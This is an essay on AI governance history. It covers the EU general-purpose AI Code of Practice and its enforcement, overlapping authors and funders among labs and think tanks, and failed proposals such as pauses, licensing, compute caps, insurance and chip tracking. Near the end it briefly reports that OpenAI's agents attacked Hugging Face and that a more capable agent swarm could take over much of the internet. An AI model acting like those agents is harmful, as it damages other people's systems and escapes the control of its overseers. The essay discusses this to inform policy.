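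In the other rows, the Code keeps the structure but leaves out Anthropic's figures. This made the text acceptable to companies with different methods and less likely to go out of date. It also makes a breach harder to prove, because a regulator can check whether a lab tested after a fourfold increase in compute, but whether its safety margin was "appropriate" is a matter of opinion.

The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the Code drew largely on what companies already did or had promised internationally. The table supports that, but the Code requires more in some places. For example, companies must assess manipulation, which is not among the three kinds of danger in OpenAI's framework. The Code is also harder to abandon than a company's own promise. Anthropic, a signatory, cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, but the Code's rule on when to proceed has no exception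 for competitive pressure. Anthropic still judges for itself whether a risk is acceptable, however.

The Code also influenced METR, whose staff had helped start the approach. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that any company can copy. Its headings follow the Code's, and METR based an earlier version on the Code's third draft.

### Signatories and refusals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright rules, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

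Kaplan's argument about outside evaluation was fair, since Article 55 doesn't mention it. Signing is voluntary, which is the usual reply, but the Commission also enforces the Act, and a company that expects closer scrutiny for refusing isn't choosing freely. The pressure was not overwhelming, though, since Meta refused to sign.

The lobbying paper also asked for a grace period for signatories and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and technology businesses pressed the Commission to postpone enforcement of the Act. The Commission declined, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Under the Act's timetable, however, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began.

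### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Britain's institute had about as many technical researchers after its first year, but they did not also have to enforce a law.

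The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One, about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

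Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. The requests had also gone to Chinese companies, and the Commission had not named any recipients. A request does not mean that a company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, which would be the first real test of whether 36 people are enough. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative before August and thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which partly makes up for the Code's weak wording on them.

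### Holding the pen and sending comments

The nine people who wrote the safety chapter could put their ideas directly into the Code. The clearest example is Anderljung, the first-named author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 2023 paper proposed that developers assess risks before release, submit to outside scrutiny, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring afterwards. The Code requires all four. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped to set up a government testing institute, and the chapter's detailed rules on how to run a test seem to draw on that experience.

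The drafters had to stay within the Act, respond to the companies and satisfy the AI Office, which had chosen them. The Office picked them partly for their expertise in frontier risk, which suggests it already wanted a text about frontier risk. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs described "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

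The Code would very probably have required a safety framework even if other people had written it. The Act required risk assessment, most of the leading labs had frameworks by early 2025, and the drafters could copy from the Seoul text. Compulsory outside evaluation was less certain. The Act allowed for internal testing alone, companies objected to the outside evaluation requirement, and it could realistically have been removed. Drafters with less experience of testing might well have dropped it.

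Groups that only sent comments had much less influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued for outside evaluation, but the first draft also called for it. The institute's objections on the scope of risks and on whistleblowers changed little, as did CAIDP's objections. RAND had no author on the panel, but the most recognisable passage in the chapter came from its work, because it had published a usable definition before the drafters needed one. METR may have more influence from now on, because officials must decide what "appropriate" means and METR has a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing loss of control.

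## Joint authorship, job moves and shared funders

Two of the nine people who wrote the safety chapter of the EU Code, Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, had earlier written papers with staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several proposals that later became rules appeared in papers like these, so a lab may deserve as much credit for a rule as the think tank that claims it. Some authors later took government jobs, and one donor has funded several of the groups involved.

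### Four papers by mixed teams

In April 2019, 35 people met in San Francisco to discuss trust in AI development. They included Paul Christiano, Jack Clark, Helen Toner of CSET and Jeff Alstott, later of RAND. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) built on the workshop's ideas and made ten recommendations for checking what AI developers claim about their systems.

Three more papers by mixed teams followed in 2023 and 2024. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explained how tests for dangerous abilities should guide a lab's decisions about training and releasing models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues) came out two months later. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined how governments could use their control over chips to monitor and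 steer AI development.

| Paper | Authors | Authors at companies that develop AI models | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, April 2020 | 59 | 15 (OpenAI 10, Google 5) | Five people: two at OpenAI, two at Cambridge, and one in Montreal who did part of the work at OpenAI |
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | 21 | 13 (Google DeepMind 10, OpenAI 2, Anthropic 1) | First author at Google DeepMind |
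| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | 24 | 8 (OpenAI 4, Google DeepMind 2, Microsoft 1, Cohere 1) | Six people: two at OpenAI, one at Google DeepMind, three at think tanks |
| Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 | 19 | 5 (all OpenAI) | Three corresponding authors, at OpenAI, GovAI and Cambridge |

Company staff were a majority only on the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, but a headcount can understate their role. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists its six leading authors alphabetically, which is the only reason Anderljung's name comes first. A note credits three of the six with writing and research, and two of those three, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked for OpenAI. The third was Anderljung. The count of eight also leaves out Yonadav Shavit, who worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor.

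The four papers have 123 author credits but only 95 different authors. Seven people contributed to at least three of the papers, and Anderljung and Shahar Avin of Cambridge contributed to all four. If two of these papers recommend the same thing, that is weaker support for it than two papers by unconnected teams would be.

Three of the four papers note that their authors may disagree with parts of them, as Sara Hooker later did over compute thresholds. It would therefore be wrong to treat *Frontier AI Regulation* as the official position of GovAI or OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper on GovAI's website, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues accepted that having several co-authors at OpenAI raised concerns about bias towards AI developers, and called this suspicion "healthy".

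### Proposals that later became rules

Each of the first three papers contains several proposals that companies or governments later took up:

- Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers run red-team exercises, which seven companies promised to do at the White House in 2023. They also wanted developers to share information about incidents, and the EU and California now require reports to officials. Their request for more public money for academic computing resembles California's plan for a public cluster.
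- Shevlane and colleagues urged labs to write internal policies for running tests and acting on the results. Anthropic published one that September. They also suggested a minimum period for testing before release, and the EU Code now suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.
- Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report to the government, as President Biden's order required until President Trump revoked it. They also suggested whistleblower protections, which California enacted in SB 53.

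The fourth paper's most practical suggestion was to require cloud providers and AI developers to report on training compute. Biden's order had already dealt with reporting by both, so the paper came too late to originate the idea.

Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework behind its responsible scaling policy. But four months earlier, the paper by Shevlane and colleagues had recommended that labs delay or pause training if test results were worrying enough. It also listed "careful scaling", meaning training a smaller or weaker model than planned, as a possible response. Its co-authors included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Christiano, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the design of responsible scaling policies. The idea may well have come from Christiano, but ten of the co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, which did not publish its own framework until a year after the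 paper.

### People who changed employers

The author lists show some job moves. In 2020 Jade Leung worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which then housed GovAI, and by May 2023 she was at OpenAI. She joined the British government's Taskforce that autumn and later became chief technology officer of the testing institute that grew out of it. By 2023 Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, was at Google DeepMind, and Clark had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

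Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but gave up that seat when he took the government job. He helped design the tests, advised the lab that first adopted them in a policy, and then worked for a government body that ran similar tests. When such a body uses an idea from ARC Evals, it is hard to say whether a nonprofit influenced the government or an official acted on what he already believed.

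Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and worked on if-then commitments with ARC Evals and then for the Carnegie Endowment. He gave feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation* and joined Anthropic in early 2025. He has worked for or with a funder, a nonprofit, a think tank and a lab that all promoted much the same idea.

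Tantum Collins spent five years at Google DeepMind, attended the 2019 workshop and co-authored *Frontier AI Regulation*. In a letter to the commerce secretary published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Cruz pointed out that Collins later worked for the National Security Council. The document Cruz cited is from February 2024, four months after Biden signed his AI order, so it does not show that Collins helped to draft the order.

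Officials also move to think tanks. The news site Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staff members who worked on AI policy and found that most of the top ones went to universities and think tanks, while some joined the AI industry. A proposal that a think tank publishes in 2026 may therefore repeat something its author wrote in government.

### One donor and several institutions

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. Politico reported in December 2023 that the funder had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

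It also provided the first $2.9 million for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technical experts and places them in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Washington Examiner reported these figures in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe. Two of Horizon's senior staff had worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board.

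Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. By 2025 his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

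Matheny was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. The role gave him no shares. He was still a trustee in autumn 2023, while RAND staff were helping the White House with an order that would regulate Anthropic. He left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz objected to the seat in September 2024, nine months after Matheny had left.

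Shared funding makes it harder to judge whether a rule would have existed anyway. Suppose a Senate aide reads a CSET paper and a RAND paper that both recommend reports on large training runs, and a Horizon fellow in the office agrees. The aide might conclude that three independent sources support the idea. But if one donor funded all three because it liked their views, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the idea was widespread.

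### What the critics say

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the network's focus on long-term risks could distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies.

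Cruz made almost the opposite complaint in his July 2024 letter, alleging regulatory capture. He argued that the executive order would protect established AI companies by burdening their smaller competitors, and that staff paid by outside groups were helping to carry it out. His evidence on staffing was mostly circumstantial. The White House had said in April that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI roles, and Cruz suggested that borrowed staff had done the rest. He wrote to four agencies asking for information, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

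Both complaints could be partly right. Rules on future models might distract legislators from present harms and also be easier for large companies to comply with. But the simple version of the capture argument, that labs wrote these rules to keep out competitors, does not easily explain SB 1047, which safety nonprofits sponsored and OpenAI opposed.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has a narrower objection. He thinks it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The Examiner's examples concern chip export controls, which many effective altruists support. A Horizon fellow with the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls", and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which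 would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

In late 2024 Cruz also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He pointed out that GovAI was a British organisation, that its staff had lobbied in Washington, and that it was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British testing institute. These facts show that GovAI wanted to influence American policy, which it did openly, but not that the British government was directing it.

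Another criticism is that too few kinds of people take part. Brundage and colleagues admitted this about their own 2019 workshop. Fewer than a third of participants were women, and they wanted more people of colour and people from low-income communities, and more geographic and political variety. This matters for policy even if nobody has a financial conflict. A small group that meets often can come to share assumptions, such as the importance of the very largest models, and officials who consult only that group may never hear those assumptions questioned.

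### The replies

Open Philanthropy lists its grants publicly and Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, though Lazzaro described the foundation's influence as covert. The government discloses less about its side of the arrangement. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to the government and keep paying them, but agencies don't have to report these assignments to the federal personnel office. Cruz was right to complain about this, and a public list of the assignments would be an inexpensive remedy.

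Hiring people this way is legal, and the Biden and Trump administrations both used the act to bring in AI experts. Donors don't always pay the salaries. When Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House, Georgetown University continued to pay him, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Horizon pays its own fellows, so Stretton's objection applies more to that arrangement than to Buchanan's.

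Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves each fellow's work to the host office. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and both RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation have hosted fellows. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls. These points are a reasonable defence against the charge of partisanship but a weaker one against the charge of narrowness, because a programme can influence policy by choosing which subjects its fellows know well.

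The most persuasive reply is that donors often support people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so the first grants can't have been meant to raise the value of his shares. He more likely funded the think tanks and invested in the lab because he believed advanced AI was both important and dangerous. Even so, his money helped one set of views reach officials more often than others.

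Similar arrangements have served people who wanted less regulation. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a White House science official. Schmidt, who had investments in AI companies, also chaired a national commission on AI whose other members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. The commission pressed for much more public spending on AI, and Winters, a lawyer at a privacy group, objected that it proposed few specific protections for the public.

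### Measuring influence

Much of the public evidence on influence consists of claims and single examples. Schmidt's commission wrote on Twitter in 2021 that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", but it had an interest in claiming a high number. Cruz noted that a draft guide from the US standards agency on preventing misuse of AI models cited GovAI several times, which shows that the drafters had read its work.

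Counting citations would be more systematic, but the count would need careful cleaning. For example, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites *Frontier AI Regulation* alongside the British guide to safety practices, the EU AI Act and Biden's order as sources of possible requirements for developers. Anderljung and Jonas Schuett of GovAI helped write both papers, so the citation is not independent recognition of the earlier paper's importance.

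A researcher could also use software to search laws for long phrases from earlier papers. This would have found RAND's definition of an attacker in the EU Code and the phrase on "integer or floating-point operations" that SB 53 took from Biden's order. It would miss any idea that reached a drafter in conversation or through a new colleague. It also couldn't identify which of a paper's 24 authors supplied a sentence.

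### Three rules for giving credit

Who gets credit for an idea depends partly on the rule used. Credit can go to whoever published the idea first, to whoever first described it in enough detail for someone to carry it out, or to the organisation that first put it into practice. For testing by outsiders, these rules can give very different answers.

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues published the first paper in this history to recommend third-party audits of AI systems. They asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and pay for such audits, and did not say how an audit should work.

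Shevlane and colleagues published the first fairly complete design in May 2023. They distinguished a lab's own tests from research by outsiders and from formal audits, and explained how the results should affect training, release and security. They also suggested that a lab might eventually need an auditor's or regulator's approval before a risky training run.

OpenAI was the first adopter, having the Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, two months before the complete design appeared. Shevlane and colleagues cited this test and a similar one on Anthropic's Claude as early work of the kind they wanted, so the design partly described what labs and testers were already doing.

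Under the three rules, credit goes to a large team led from OpenAI, Cambridge and Montreal, a smaller one led from Google DeepMind, and OpenAI. No think tank receives credit, although staff of CSET and RAND contributed to the 2020 paper and GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, contributed to the 2023 one. METR, which did the testing under its earlier name, doesn't receive credit either. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was an author of the 2020 paper, but she worked for OpenAI at the time.

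## Proposals that were not adopted

Explaining why some ideas were adopted requires comparing them with ideas that were not. Compute thresholds had a clear number and became law, but this is weak evidence that clear numbers help unless the proposals that failed lacked them. Seven well-known proposals had not become rules by early December 2026, though Congress was close to passing a version of one.

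### Giving away a windfall

GovAI, then part of Oxford University, published the Windfall Clause in 2020. Cullen O'Keefe, its first author, later worked at OpenAI. Under the proposal, a lab would sign a binding contract, well before it became rich, to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a substantial share of the world's economic output.

Suppose a lab promised 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so the lab would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $1 trillion, more than any company has ever made. If its profit were $2 trillion, it would owe about $200 billion.

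The closest arrangement came before the paper, in 2019, when OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and assigned the rest to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. No lab appears to have signed a windfall clause. Signing would have cost a lab nothing for years, but no regulator, customer or rival was pressing labs to sign. A lab that signed alone would also have had to explain to investors why it was giving away part of its largest possible profits.

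### Pauses, licences and caps

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no lab paused. Musk launched his own lab, xAI, the same year.

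"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A lab that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others, and no government had clear power to stop them all. The GPT-4 threshold was also hard to apply. Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 had used, so a rival could not have told which of its own training runs the letter covered. Some of the letter's smaller requests did better. It asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and seven months later President Biden's executive order required reports on large clusters, although RAND had also asked for these.

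The institute's later letter called for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and had more than 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

Licensing, which Altman had requested in May 2023, would let a regulator refuse permission to train or release a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed it as one option that July. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a framework in which an independent body would license developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, but Congress never voted on it. Their 2025 bill, which has not become law, would bar developers from releasing a frontier model unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

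Licensing also lost its best-known supporter in May 2025, when Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Opponents argued that licences would protect companies that could afford the lawyers. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models ruled out using it to create a mandatory licence. But the idea still has support. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

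A compute cap, like a compute threshold, is set as an amount of compute, but it would forbid training above that amount. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that governments should cap the compute anyone could use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improved. No government has come close to adopting one. A cap would hurt the strongest labs most, and American officials worry that China would keep training above the limit.

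The nearest American proposal is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar describes this as AI "too powerful for humans to control". His description is closer to what people fear than a compute figure, but much harder to measure before training.

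### An international agency

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Blair and Hague hoped their Sentinel laboratory would grow into something similar. Others have called for a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory, where countries would share the cost and control of the most advanced research.

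Governments have built institutions much weaker than an international inspection agency. The testing institutes formed an international network in 2024, and in September 2026 the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Neither the network nor the hotline gives anyone the right to inspect a lab. Nuclear inspectors work in countries that have agreed to let them in, but the US and China both treat their AI companies as a strategic advantage. The hotline leaves some hope of cooperation, but there is no sign of an agency.

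### Mandatory insurance

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for requiring AI developers to carry insurance, so that they would pay for more of the risk in advance. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. For example, if a lab worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $100 million.

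Compulsory liability insurance for AI came closest to adoption in Europe, before Weil's paper. In 2020 the European Parliament called for this requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission left it out of the liability directive proposed in 2022, then abandoned the directive in 2025. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require insurance either.

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. The coverage needed for one might also exceed what private insurers could pay. The US handled this problem for nuclear power in 1957 by requiring operators to carry insurance and limiting their liability. Legislators could do the same for AI, but limiting liability would remove some of the deterrence that insurance is meant to provide.

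### Controls built into chips

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed building security features into AI chips that could verify the chips' location or enforce limits on their use. Shavit's 2023 plan for chips that save training snapshots was an early version of the idea.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip replies using a secret key that nobody can copy. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

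Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require chip tracking to stop smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster claims that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

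In November 2026, politicians in both parties pressed for the Chip Security Act and two other export bills, which were already in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had commented on the bills' text but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

By early December congressional leaders had agreed to keep all three in the final defence bill. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its software, which can report where chips are. The Act would therefore bring in location checks, possibly without new hardware, but would not limit what a chip can be used for. Usage controls, the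 more ambitious half of the 2024 proposal, have not been adopted.

### The failures beside the successes

The table compares these seven proposals with five that companies or governments adopted. The ratings are rough judgements, made with the outcomes already known.

| Proposal | Cost to developers | Existing legal authority | Measurable trigger | Support from a lab | Other countries must agree |
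|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted** | | | | | |
| Duties above a compute threshold | Low | Yes for US reports in 2023; new laws elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published safety frameworks | Low | Not needed for company policies | Partly: labs set their own | Yes | No |
| Testing by outsiders | Low to medium | Not needed for voluntary tests | Partly | Yes | No |
| Government testing institutes | Low | Yes | No | Yes | No |
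| Incident reporting | Low | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| **Not adopted** | | | | | |
| Windfall Clause | None until profits are enormous | Not needed | Yes | No | No |
| Six-month pause | High | No | No | No | In practice, probably |
| Licensing | Medium to high | No | Possible | Yes, at first | No |
| Compute cap | High | No | Yes | No | In practice, probably |
| International agency | Uncertain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
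| Mandatory insurance | Medium | No | No | None known | No |
| Location checks on chips (near adoption) | Low; chipmakers pay | Partly, through export controls | Yes | Yes | No |

The adopted proposals differ from the others most clearly in cost and lab support. Every adopted proposal was fairly cheap and had a lab's support. Anthropic, for example, said in its statement on the Paris summit that governments should enforce the transparency of safety plans. Of the seven proposals that were not adopted, only location checks meet both conditions, and they are close to becoming law.

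Existing legal authority seems to matter less, because legislators can create it if they want to, as the EU and California did when they passed laws requiring incident reports. Clear triggers don't guarantee adoption either, since the Windfall Clause and compute caps have some of the clearest and were not adopted. None of the adopted ideas needed agreement between countries, but neither did licensing and insurance, which were not adopted.

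### Exceptions to the pattern

The Commerce Department never finished its rule requiring checks on foreign cloud customers, although the checks would have cost labs little and Microsoft and OpenAI supported similar ones. In the EU Code of Practice, by contrast, the drafters kept outside evaluation over companies' objections.

Location checks fit the pattern only if the cost to chipmakers is ignored. Nvidia had the money and political access to resist them, and in 2025 it used both, with White House support, to get a different chip bill removed from the defence package. By late 2026 the proposal's cost and design had barely changed, but the scandal had made Nvidia's opposition much less persuasive.

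Proposals may also become less expensive on the way to adoption. California's frontier law costs little to comply with because it lacks the expensive parts of SB 1047. If Newsom had signed that bill, the table would include an expensive adopted law. Cost and lab support are also related, since labs prefer rules that cost them little.

Twelve cases are too few to prove why proposals were or were not adopted. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations are untested, and it is easy to find a rule that fits the twelve afterwards. The comparison also covers the famous failures and misses many duller proposals that failed unnoticed. It is still good evidence that the originators did not always get what they wanted.

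### From a pause to "pacing"

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

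*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Fortune. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. By one comparison with LinkedIn profiles in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, whereas no lab had endorsed the 2023 letter.

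Mowshowitz thinks the cautious wording attracted so many signatures because people can support preparing to slow down without believing that the time has come. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the wording "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. The comparison is fair about the size of the danger, but a country can close a bridge without needing a rival country to close its own.

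On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs must slow down now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei's plan combined embedded evaluators, common standards and limits among labs in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with governments such as China's. Labs would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He warned that labs would find some forms of coordination legally difficult without government support. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

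On 30 November he proposed a federal law. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wants developers to assess risks and accept outside evaluators, and the government to be able to halt a model too powerful to contain. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

The waiting period matters most if AI research becomes very fast. If AI agents could build a new generation of models every 30 days, a 90-day wait would stretch each generation to 120 days, and a lab could produce about three a year instead of twelve. A lab that needs six months for each generation would be slowed much less, because it could use its older models to prepare the next one during the wait.

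Amodei has an interest in rules that slow everyone down, because they could let a company near the front keep its lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares. But Anthropic had also just delayed training its next model, at some cost. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar appeal the same day, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

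### The government's refusal

President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and protect an American monopoly. The accord Trump signed with AI executives later that month doesn't require any lab to slow down.

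The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for a law, though probably not enough for a strict one. From January, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass the Senate, and eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to survive a veto. Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that one able to survive a veto might be too weak to be useful.

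Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement. These rules are the part of the pacing agenda closest to a bill that could pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Casar thinks the proposals are too weak and still wants a ban.

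The main argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train on American models' outputs and copy methods that American labs have shown to work. If American labs released their models later, Chinese labs would have less to copy, so a delay might shrink the lead only slightly. Limits on compute would shrink it more, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. If these estimates are right, the US could start slowing down alone, but they are uncertain, and a Chinese lab that stopped copying might find better methods of its own.

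### Whether the 2023 originators helped

The Future of Life Institute was the first to call publicly for a pause, but its letter probably had little direct influence on the 2026 proposals. Amodei linked to the letter in September and wrote that the idea "made little sense back then", because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weaker ones of 2023. A supporter of the letter could reply that governments might have used the time to build the tools that the July statement says are missing.

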